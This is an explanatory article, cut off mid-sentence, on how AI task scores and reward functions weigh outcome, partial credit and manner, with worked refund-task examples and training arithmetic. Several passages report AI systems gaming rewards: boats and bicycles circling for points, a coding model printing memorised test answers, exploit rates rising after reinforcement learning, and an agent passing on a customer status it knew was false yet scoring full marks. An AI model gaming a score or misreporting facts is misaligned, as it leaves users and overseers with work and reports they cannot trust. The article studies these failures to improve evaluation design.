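# Partial credit and scoring how a task is done in AI task specifications and reward functions

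## What a task score can record: outcome, degree and manner

A task score is a number that records how an AI system did on a piece of work. Developers use these scores to compare finished systems and to shape a system's behavior during training. A score can mark the task as passed or failed, give partial credit for an incomplete task, or rate how the system went about it. The choice can change how systems rank and, in training, how they learn to behave. It has become more important with the spread of agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps, for example to look up an order, send a refund or edit a file. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators typically judge agents by accuracy and only sometimes also consider partial correctness.

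Scoring starts from a task specification, which states what the system should do and what counts as having done it. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated industries. Each task specifies the customer's goal and opening message, the starting state of the business records, the tools the agent may use, the policies and procedures in force, and the details the customer must confirm before anything goes through. The goal, together with some facts known only to the simulated customer, determines the right result. The policies and confirmation details limit how the agent may reach it.

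Specifications often omit details. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, describes tasks in which the agent must write a script but isn't told where to save it, while the grading code checks one particular location. An agent can follow such instructions exactly and still fail.

A reward function is the rule that turns a system's behaviour into a number that training is meant to increase. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards given once at the end of a response, at the end of each reasoning step, or at every token (a word or part of a word in the model's text). Rewards given at any of these points can be fractional or simply yes or no, so their timing doesn't determine whether they give partial credit.

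Evaluation and training can use the same score, but errors in it have different consequences. People reading an evaluation score decide what to do about it, and can check the record of what the system did if they doubt the score. In training, the score changes the model directly, so any behaviour that scores highly becomes more likely, including behaviour that nobody meant to reward.

Developers also often train on one score and evaluate with another. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded some models only for programs that passed every test and others for the fraction of tests passed. They compared all the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every test. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because one success in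 several tries is not enough for customer service. An agent that succeeds in three out of four attempts on average has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%.

### Outcome, degree and manner

A score can record three facts about an attempt. The outcome is whether the system reached the goal. The degree is how much of the goal it reached. The manner is how it did the work, including procedure, care, honesty, side effects and style.

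Anthropic distinguishes the final state of the agent's surroundings from the transcript, the full record of messages and actions. A scorer can judge outcome and degree from the final state, but usually needs the transcript to judge manner. For example, an agent may tell a customer that a flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

Yu and colleagues open their paper with an example in which two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised bank transaction. The bank requires customers who report an error orally to confirm it in writing, and US rules (Regulation E) require the bank to tell them so and give them the address. Only one of the agents gives the customer this information. The two dispute records are identical, so inspecting them would not distinguish the agents.

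Manner is also distinct from the quality of the finished product, although people often describe both as "how well" something was done. If code works but is badly written, the flaw is in the product, and a reviewer can find it by reading the code without knowing how the agent produced it. If an agent refunds the correct amount without authorisation, the fault lies entirely in what it did before issuing the refund. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of systems that build documents, software and similar objects, also distinguishes the delivered artifact from the trajectory of its construction, and treats the two as related but not interchangeable. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) gives the example of an agent that compares the performance of two companies. Two runs can end in the same report even though the agent obtained its information differently.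 An assessor needs the record of the process to tell the runs apart, and needs the report itself to tell whether it meets the request. If a specification asks for readable code or a well-organised report, a shortfall in that quality counts towards degree rather than manner, since the system delivered only part of what it was asked for.

Failures of manner vary in seriousness. *ClawTrack* (2026), which marks agents turn by turn, describes a "lucky pass" in which the agent earned a perfect task score but only 0.38 for process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. Many users would forgive that waste. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), which audited agents on τ-bench, reports a worse case. A customer with a regular airline membership insisted that she was a Gold member. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her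 as regular, and then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. It received full marks because it had left the database unchanged, as the task required.

It is not always clear whether an item belongs to degree or manner. Anthropic recommends partial credit for a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but never issues the refund, which counts the identity check as a completed part of the task. A specification writer can also change which category an item belongs to. If a company logs every identity check in the customer's file, the check becomes part of the final state, and an ordinary inspection of the records will cover it.

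### One refund task, scored several ways

Suppose a customer who paid $40 for a kettle and $60 for a lamp has returned both and asks for a refund. The specification requires the agent to refund what she paid for each item. It also requires the agent to verify her identity with security questions before opening the account, get her agreement before sending any money, and send a written confirmation afterwards.

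A quick agent asks only for the customer's name, opens her account, and does everything else correctly, refunding $40 for the kettle and $60 for the lamp. A thorough agent follows all three steps and refunds the kettle correctly, but it refunds the lamp at its current price of $70 instead of the $60 she paid. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) checks for these two kinds of error separately in customer-service agents. One check flags an agent that opens an account based only on a name, and another flags a refund larger than the customer's payment.

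| Score | Quick agent | Thorough agent | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the refunds | 1 | 0 | Quick |
| Partial credit on the refunds | 1 | 0.5 | Quick |
| Manner: all three steps followed | 0 | 1 | Thorough |
| Partial credit on the refunds, with the identity check as a gate | 0 | 0.5 | Thorough |

Partial credit narrows the gap between the agents without changing their order, because it measures the refunds more finely and the quick agent got the refunds right. The order changes only when the score includes manner. The last row includes it through a gate, a condition whose violation sets the whole score to zero. Other ways of combining the same facts produce a tie. Both agents score 0 if a pass requires both refunds and all three steps, and both score 0.8 if each of these five items earns a fifth of the marks.

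Which agent a company would prefer depends on facts that the table doesn't include. The thorough agent cost the company $10, while the quick agent cost it nothing this time because the caller was who she claimed to be. But the quick agent would have served an impostor who knew her name in the same way.

The quick agent would do well on τ-bench, a widely used benchmark. An attempt earns 1 if the final database matches the one correct end state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that meeting these conditions may be necessary but not sufficient for success. For example, an agent could pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaches policy. They accepted this limitation because the score is fast to compute and requires no subjective judgement.

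Checks on conduct can also change how real models rank. Cao and colleagues multiplied the τ-bench result by six yes-or-no checks, such as whether the agent kept to policy and reported data accurately, so that failing any one check brought the score to zero. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 without the checks and trailed by 0.16 to 0.27 with them. A language model made most of these judgements, but the researchers reviewed a random sample of 150 and agreed with 89%. An error rate of that size is unlikely to account for such a large change.

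Evidence from CXBench supports the same conclusion, though with less certainty for any single pair of models. In that benchmark, deepseek-v4-flash reached the right business result in 77.5% of tasks, compared with 64.2% for gpt-5.4. But gpt-5.4 more often reached the right result while also meeting every procedural requirement, doing so in 20.8% of tasks compared with 13.3% for deepseek-v4-flash. Each model attempted only 120 tasks, and the margins of error on the 20.8% and 13.3% figures overlap.

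### Tests, rubrics and model judges

A test is code that returns yes or no on a stated condition, such as whether a refund record exists or whether a program gives the right output. Tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject good work that takes an unexpected form. On the benchmark CORE-Bench, a researcher at Anthropic found that the grading penalised the answer 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991….

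A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a person or program uses to mark a response or a course of action. It suits work with many acceptable answers, such as a research report or a conversation with an upset customer, but vague criteria lead to inconsistent marks.

A model judge is a language model that decides whether work meets the criteria, or how good it is. Model judges can read far more free text than any human team could, but their verdicts vary from run to run and developers need to calibrate them against human experts. The choice of judge matters a great deal when scoring manner. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) reports an experiment in which model judges marked how agents had worked without knowing how the attempts ended. The experiment tested whether these marks helped to predict a later consequence once the outcome and the cost were known. Marks from four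 judges of 4 to 14 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) did not detectably improve the prediction, but marks from a 32-billion-parameter judge on the same attempts did.

Any of these instruments can record outcome, degree or manner. In Anthropic's example of a refund task, code checks the records for a processed refund, which is outcome, and searches the transcript for a call to the identity-check tool, which is manner. A model judge with a rubric then marks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. These are also aspects of manner, but code can hardly measure them.

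### How training uses the score

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. Group-relative training is a common version for language models. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it, and DeepSeek later applied it on a larger scale to its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model makes several attempts at the same task (64 per question in DeepSeekMath) and the reward function scores each one. The training program then compares each attempt with its own group:

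advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. An attempt has a positive advantage if it scored above the group's mean. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the refund task. The table shows each reward with its distance from the group mean in brackets.

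| Attempt | Pass or fail | Partial credit | Partial credit with identity gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refunds right, no identity check | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (+0.375) | 0 (−0.375) |
| One refund right, every step followed | 0 (−0.5) | 0.5 (−0.125) | 0.5 (+0.125) |
| Both refunds right, every step followed | 1 (+0.5) | 1 (+0.375) | 1 (+0.625) |
| No refund right, no identity check | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.625) | 0 (−0.375) |
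| Group mean | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is 0.5, so both attempts with correct refunds have an advantage of +1 and the other two have −1. Training therefore reinforces the attempt without an identity check as strongly as the faultless one. When the reward comes only at the end, as in the simpler of the two versions in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so the model becomes more likely to open an account when given only a name, as well as to issue the correct refund.

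Partial credit raises the advantage of the thorough attempt with one wrong refund from −1 to about −0.3. The advantage is still negative because half marks fall below this group's mean. If the other three attempts had all scored zero, half marks would have been above the mean, and training would have reinforced the attempt, including its wrong refund. The effect of partial credit therefore depends on the scores of the other attempts in the group. When the identity check is a gate, the signs switch, giving the thorough attempt an advantage of about +0.3 and the attempt with perfect refunds but no check an advantage of about −0.9.

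Li and colleagues point out that if all the attempts in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This happens often on hard tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, since every attempt may fail. The problem, usually called sparse reward, is the main reason developers turn to partial credit.

Training of this kind can also lead to reward hacking, or gaming the score, in which a system raises its measured score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies another's homework to get the marks. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, gave the first formal definition, in which a system optimises an imperfect stand-in for the true reward and does poorly by the true reward as a result.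 The quick agent's missing identity check might start as an oversight, but repeated training on a score that covers only the refunds could make it a habit, because the check takes effort and adds nothing to the score.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning encourages this kind of behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on a benchmark designed to elicit exploits. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3 with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family and one test protocol, so the size of the difference may not carry over to other models.

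## The case for pass or fail

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, advise designers to use the reward to tell a system "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a designer should reward a chess program for winning, but not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. Both usually help, but a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

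Designers can still use what they know about good play. Sutton and Barto recommend building that knowledge into the program's starting behaviour or its first estimates of how promising each position is. Further training can then correct mistakes there, but not mistakes in the reward, because training adjusts the program to increase the reward as it was specified.

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, is a strong example of pass or fail scoring. It saw no human games and received a reward only for the final result. After about three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day or so and eventually chose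 new variations on classical sequences over the standard ones. A reward for playing like an expert would have discouraged those variations. However, Go suits this method unusually well because every game has a winner, so a program that plays itself always has some successes to learn from. A weak model attempting a hard programming problem may have none.

The textbook principle also doesn't require every reward to be 0 or 1. Sutton and Barto's own examples include a robot that earns a point for each can it collects and a robot arm that loses a little for jerky movements. The designers want more cans and smoother motion for their own sake. Supporters of pass-or-fail scores therefore need further arguments, which concern how well a final check matches the goal, what a half-finished job is worth, how much effort checking takes, and what systems do when they can earn reward for intermediate steps.

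### The final check and the goal

A developer who wants a working program can run tests to see whether it works. Any other score, such as the number of tests passed or the tidiness of the reasoning, depends on a guess about what leads to a working program. As Li and colleagues point out, programmers already judge code by whether it passes all its tests, so most developers who train models to write code use the same standard for the reward.

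The argument for pass or fail depends on the quality of the check. *DeepCoder* (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming model with 14 billion parameters that earned a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Some problems had hundreds of tests, too many to run, so the team used at most 15 per problem, keeping those with the longest inputs as the most challenging. The team also found that problems with fewer than five tests encouraged gaming, because the model learned to recognise common test cases and print memorised answers. A program that does this for every test earns the full reward, so an all-or-nothing rule does not prevent this kind of gaming. The team improved the check by dropping those problems and kept the all-or-nothing reward.

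A check can also leave out something the designer cares about. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot earns 1 for escaping a maze and 0 at all other times, and it still shows no improvement after training for a while. If the robot always gets out eventually, a slow escape earns as much as a fast one. Elsewhere they describe a common alternative that subtracts one point for every time step before the robot escapes. The total reward can then take many values, but it still describes only what the designer wants.

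A defender of pass or fail could instead set a time limit and count a late escape as a failure. Similarly, a pass on the refund task could require the identity check as well as the correct refunds. A designer can therefore use pass or fail and still account for how a task is done, but must decide in advance which lapses are serious enough to fail the whole attempt.

### What a half-finished result is worth

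Some results are useless until they are complete. A proof with a gap doesn't establish its theorem, and nobody can use a patch that fixes a bug but stops the program from building. A score of 0.9 for such a patch would suggest that the user got most of the benefit, when they got none.

The fraction of tests passed can also be a poor measure of how close an attempt came. Suppose a program must print YES if a number is prime and NO if it isn't, and ten of the fifteen test numbers are not prime. A one-line program that always prints NO passes ten tests and scores 0.67. A program with correct logic that prints "Yes" and "No" fails every test because of the capitalisation and scores 0, although a programmer could fix it in seconds. A pass-or-fail score gives both programs 0, which at least doesn't rank the useless one higher. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in real training, where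 rewarding the pass rate can reinforce brute-force methods and programs fitted to the particular tests, while penalising nearly correct programs that need a small fix.

The argument is weaker where part of a task is complete in itself. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, divides each problem into subtasks with different limits on the input. According to Hugging Face's *Open R1*, contestants often aim for particular subtasks for partial scores, but must pass all of a subtask's tests to solve it. Giving partial credit for a problem but none for part of a subtask seems sensible. A program that handles every small input correctly is useful to someone with small inputs, but one that fails unpredictably on a third of all inputs is of little use to anyone.

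The refund task has the same structure. A customer who receives the right amount for the kettle has her $40 whatever happens with the lamp refund, so a score of 0 understates what the agent did for her. A half-finished result is worth something only if someone can use the finished part alone, and that varies between tasks that look alike.

This argument is about a result's value to its user. It doesn't show whether training should reward a failed proof, which may still be a useful step for a model learning to write proofs.

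### What a mechanical check costs

Luo and colleagues report that checking mathematical answers took almost no time, because a standard algebra program only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one. Checking code took more computing power. Each round of training covered 1,024 problems, and the team needed more than 100 sandboxes (isolated environments for running untrusted programs) working in parallel, with a limit of 6 to 12 seconds per test. Even so, no person or large model had to read the programs.

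This saving favors tests over rubrics and model judges, but it hardly favors pass or fail over partial credit, because the run that shows whether a program passed all 15 tests also shows how many it passed. An all-or-nothing check can save some computing time by stopping at the first failure, but otherwise the two scores require the same resources.

Supporters also value pass or fail scoring because its verdicts are hard to dispute. Two reviewers may disagree over whether a reply deserves six or seven out of ten for clarity, but both can see that a program crashed. Much of this agreement comes from work done before scoring. Luo and colleagues, for example, found flawed or missing tests in several popular collections of programming problems, and kept only problems whose official solution passed all the tests.

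*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families, each made up of an original question and close variants of it. The researchers discarded families whose original question people found too hard, which left 251. An audit then removed 115 of these for ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or grading problems. A model judge gives each answer a yes-or-no verdict. Another model reviewed the answers judged wrong and flagged only about 3% of them as possibly correct. So a yes-or-no verdict can be reliable even without a mechanical check, if the people who write the questions remove the doubtful ones first.

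### Agents that circled for points

Reinforcement learning researchers have long argued that a system can come to pursue the credit it gets for intermediate steps. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a distant goal. They used shaping, a method from behavioural psychology in which a trainer rewards steps towards the desired behaviour. In their early experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius.

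A simple calculation shows why the agent was rewarded for circling. Suppose it gets one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle 60 metres closer to the goal on one half of each lap, and it loses no points for moving away on the other half. After 17 laps the agent has earned 1,020 points and is back where it started. Subtracting a point for each metre it moves away would bring the total for each lap to zero. Later work developed this idea into a form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged.

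In 2016 OpenAI met a similar problem with *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent to score points, and it found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, but it still scored about 20% more than human players on average. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* suggests remedies that don't require a pass-or-fail reward. A very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the circling, and training on many similar games might let the agent infer that the aim of a race is to finish.

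In both cases the agent could earn the same credit repeatedly. Half marks for one correct refund avoid this problem, because the agent can earn them only once and a complete job always earns more. The bicycle and the boat are therefore stronger evidence against repeatable bonuses than against partial credit in general. One-time credit may still do harm if a system learns to do only the easy half of a task and stops improving, but that didn't happen in either case.

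Rewarding only the finish might also have taught the boat very little, since an untrained agent may never finish. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that an agent can wander aimlessly for long periods when rewards are this sparse, but they warn that rewards for subgoals may lead it to miss the overall goal. They are more favorable toward shaping that starts with an easily earned reward and gradually changes it into the one that matters. They also describe experiments, some by Barto, in which an agent with limited time or information got closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. The textbook's position is therefore less strict than its chess example suggests.

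### Why mathematics and code adopted pass or fail

In 2025 a pass-or-fail score became the standard reward for training language models on mathematics and code. DeepSeek's R1, released that January, did much to popularise it. There was little alternative in mathematics, because a final numerical answer is usually either right or wrong. For code, developers needed a reason to choose pass or fail over the obvious alternative of scoring the fraction of tests passed.

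Luo and colleagues explained their choice of pass or fail when they released DeepCoder in April 2025. They decided against a reward of K/N for passing K out of N tests. They worried that such partial credit might teach the model to print the answers to public tests, or might lead it to "incorrectly converge on passing simple edge cases". Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, a report on another programming model, gives a different reason for rewarding only outcomes: every problem in its training set has a verifiably correct answer. That explains why Nous Research trusted the tests, but it doesn't rule out partial credit, since the same tests could also be used to calculate a pass rate.

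DeepCoder's results show that a strict reward can work. The model solved 60.6% of problems on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, up from 53.0% before training. This matched o3-mini, then a recent OpenAI model, at its low setting. But each reward was 0 or 1, and the average rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training, so well over half of all attempts were already passing every test and sparse reward was not much of an obstacle. The team also did not report a comparable run with partial credit, so its stated reasons for avoiding partial credit remained predictions.

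DeepSeek's experience shows a limit of rewarding correct answers, even in one of the best-known successes of outcome-based training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek checked code against test cases from competitions, and also rewarded R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for describing and labelling how it reached an answer. R1-Zero did well on mathematics and code but mixed English and Chinese in ways that made its output hard to read, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language.

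### Requiring success on every attempt

Pass-or-fail scores are commonly criticized as too coarse to separate good systems. One reply is to average many verdicts. Kelly and colleagues gave each model six attempts at each of 544 questions, which produced 3,264 verdicts and a finely graded overall score. Another reply is to make passing harder by requiring the system to succeed on every one of several attempts, as the pass^k metric does.

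Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. Pass@k is then 1 − 0.1^k, and pass^k is 0.9^k.

| Attempts (k) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 81% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 8 | over 99.99% | 43.0% |
| 16 | over 99.99% | 18.5% |

Over four attempts, the same agent scores almost perfectly on pass@k, which requires at least one success, but fails about a third of the time on pass^k, which requires every attempt to succeed. It would need to succeed on about 99.3% of single attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. Pass^k is the right measure for customer service, but pass@k suits a user who can try several times and recognise a good result, such as a mathematician with a proof checker.

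The table assumes the agent is equally likely to succeed on every task. If it instead always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, both measures stay at 90% for every k. The gap between them therefore shows how much of a system's failure rate comes from inconsistency.

Kelly and colleagues estimate both pass^4 and pass@4 from six attempts at each question. If a model answers a question correctly five times out of six, only five of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the failure, so the question counts as one third on pass^4. It counts as 1 on pass@4 because every set includes a correct answer. The finished benchmark has 136 families of four questions. For a family to count in full on the strictest measure, the model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts at each, for a total of 16 successes.

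The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, averaging 96.9%. On the strictest measure, which requires four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the drop came from requiring all four questions; requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the average only to 95.5%. Grouping any four questions would have a similar effect, because a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its variants.

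The stricter measure separates models that otherwise look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts but by 29.4 points on the strictest measure. It can also reveal improvements that a lenient measure misses. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more before answering, its strict score rose from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts stayed close to 100%.

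Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had answered wrongly, so the benchmark concentrates on known weak spots and these figures don't show how models handle easy questions in general. The strict measure also treats different kinds of failure alike. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts, and counting those refusals as failures lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

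Near misses also score 0. A model judge examined one wrong answer for each question that a model got wrong at least once. It classed 40% of these answers as off by one or having a single wrong element, while a second judge put the share at 32%. For a user who needs an exact count, an answer of five mugs instead of four is wrong. But a developer trying to improve the model would want to know that the count was off by only one, which the score doesn't show.

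## The case for partial credit

Partial credit distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In training, this lets a model learn from its better failures. In evaluation, it can show that a model is improving before it completes any tasks. Both benefits depend on the credited steps leading towards the goal.

### When every attempt fails

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), whose title uses the technical abbreviation for group-relative training, gives the chance that a group's pass-or-fail rewards will all be identical and so teach the model nothing:

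p^G + (1 − p)^G

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and G is the number of attempts in the group. p^G is the chance that every attempt in the group succeeds, and (1 − p)^G is the chance that every attempt fails.

On hard tasks, almost all the wasted groups are ones in which every attempt fails. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts and makes 16 attempts at a task, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99^16, or about 85%. Using 64 attempts, as DeepSeekMath does, lowers that chance only to about 53% and takes four times as much computation per group.

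| Success rate per attempt | All 16 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 1% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |

*I-SDPO* (2026) gives the same figures for 16 attempts at 10% and 20%. It also notes that a group where every attempt succeeds is less of a problem, because the model has already found a solution. The waste therefore matters most on tasks the model can barely do, which are often the ones its developers most want it to learn.

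*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) looked for this waste in real training runs, comparing two versions of group-relative training at many points. The model performed worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86). This is weak evidence that the wasted groups hold a model back, and a weaker argument than the arithmetic, because a worse model will fail more problems anyway.

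Even when an agent rarely succeeds at a task, some of its failures can be much better than others. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 63% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right in only about 1% of attempts, but it averages 6.3 correct steps, and the number varies from attempt to attempt. If each correct step earned a reward of 0.1, nearly every group of attempts would include different rewards for training to compare.

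The standard formula for the advantage divides by the spread of the rewards, so their overall scale makes no difference. If one attempt out of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about +3.9, and it would be the same if that attempt earned only 0.1. Training therefore reinforces a lone partial success as strongly as a lone full one. This helps if the credited step leads to a solution, but otherwise it reinforces an approach that doesn't work.

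Developers have other ways to deal with uninformative groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that draw new samples when a group's rewards are identical, methods that predict which tasks will be uninformative and skip them, and methods that take a signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. Resampling and skipping save computing time, but they don't help with a task the model never completes. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* points out that no method of choosing tasks can produce a learning signal when p is zero. Partial credit can sometimes produce one if the attempts fail at different points. If every attempt fails at the first step, they all still get the same score.

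### Progress that exact matching hides

Exact-match scoring gives a mark only if the whole answer agrees with the reference. The ten-step task shows how this affects measurement.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 50% to 70% is a large improvement, but on a benchmark of 100 such tasks it would add only about three successes. Going from 90% to 95% adds 25 percentage points to the exact-match score, and going from 95% to 99% adds another 30. Someone who saw only the last column might think the model had made no progress for a long time and then improved suddenly.

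These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice, an agent that misreads a request may get every later step wrong, and one that notices a mistake may recover. This dependence changes the figures, but exact-match scores on long tasks still tend to stay near zero until individual steps become reliable.

### The debate over sudden abilities

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that some abilities, which they called emergent, were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. The reports worried people concerned with safety, because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

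*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the choice of score produced most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer has L tokens, its chance of an exact match is roughly p^L. As p improves smoothly, this chance can rise steeply, while the expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls smoothly.

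They tested this on four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. With exact matching, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply at the larger model sizes. When they rescored the same answers by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance under exact matching. A short test can easily miss this, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

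They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact matching and a multiple-choice mark of 1 or 0. This figure is informative because the benchmark often applies several scores to one task. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice mark with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities for the options are from the truth.

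*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. If an underlying score rises gradually with model size but a benchmark reports only whether the score has crossed a threshold, the result jumps from 0 to 1 even though nothing in the model changed abruptly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps in performance that a finer score did not remove. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 sets of questions. They compared performance with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, rather than with model size. On eight sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered examinations and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing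 until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. They rescored the two examination sets using the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the turning point remained.

Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score, which did improve before the turning point, but they argue that this improvement need not reflect any new ability. A simple example supports them. On a question with four options, a model that always assigns 100% probability to a randomly chosen option has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75. The second model's lower score is much better, but the model is no more able to identify the correct answer. So a graded score can improve for reasons unrelated to the ability it is supposed to measure.

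Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also doubted that the 2023 paper had fully explained away emergence. Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a yes-or-no score but rises smoothly under a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the answer depends on what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as on its mathematical form. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so for someone who needs correct sums, a model's usefulness really does jump when it starts getting every digit right.

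The choice of score should depend on the decision it will inform. A company deciding whether to let a model do its accounts should look at exact matches. A researcher trying to predict how the next model will perform has good reason to look at finer scores as well, because an exact-match score near zero is almost no help in making that prediction.

### What a cut-off costs in evidence

Splitting a graded measure into two categories also discards statistical information. The psychologist Jacob Cohen described the loss in 1983 in *The Cost of Dichotomization*. If scores follow a bell curve and a researcher splits them at the middle into high and low, their correlation with another normally distributed quantity falls to √(2/π), or about 80%, of its original size. The share of variation that the scores explain is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 2/π, or about 64%, of its original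 value.

The same factor applies to comparisons between two systems. An evaluator who splits graded scores into pass and fail at the middle needs about 1.6 times as many tasks to detect a small difference as reliably as with the original scores. The multiple grows as the pass mark moves away from the middle, to about three if only 10% of attempts pass and about 14 if only 1% pass. Pass-or-fail scoring therefore wastes the most information on hard benchmarks, where it looks most demanding.

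Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Many tasks produce one cluster of near-total failures and another of complete successes, and a cut-off between the two loses much less information. The calculation also assumes that the graded score measures what the evaluator cares about. If half the marks reward tidy formatting, a strict cut-off may remove more noise than information. An evaluator can also recover precision by collecting more verdicts, as Kelly and colleagues did with six attempts at each question, but that is expensive when a single attempt takes an agent several hours.

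### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The agent that rode its bicycle in circles shows why partial credit in training needs care. Ng, Harada and Russell offered a general solution in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Their method gives every state of a task a number called its potential, written Φ, which estimates how promising the state is. In a maze, for example, a position near the exit might have a high potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus a bonus:

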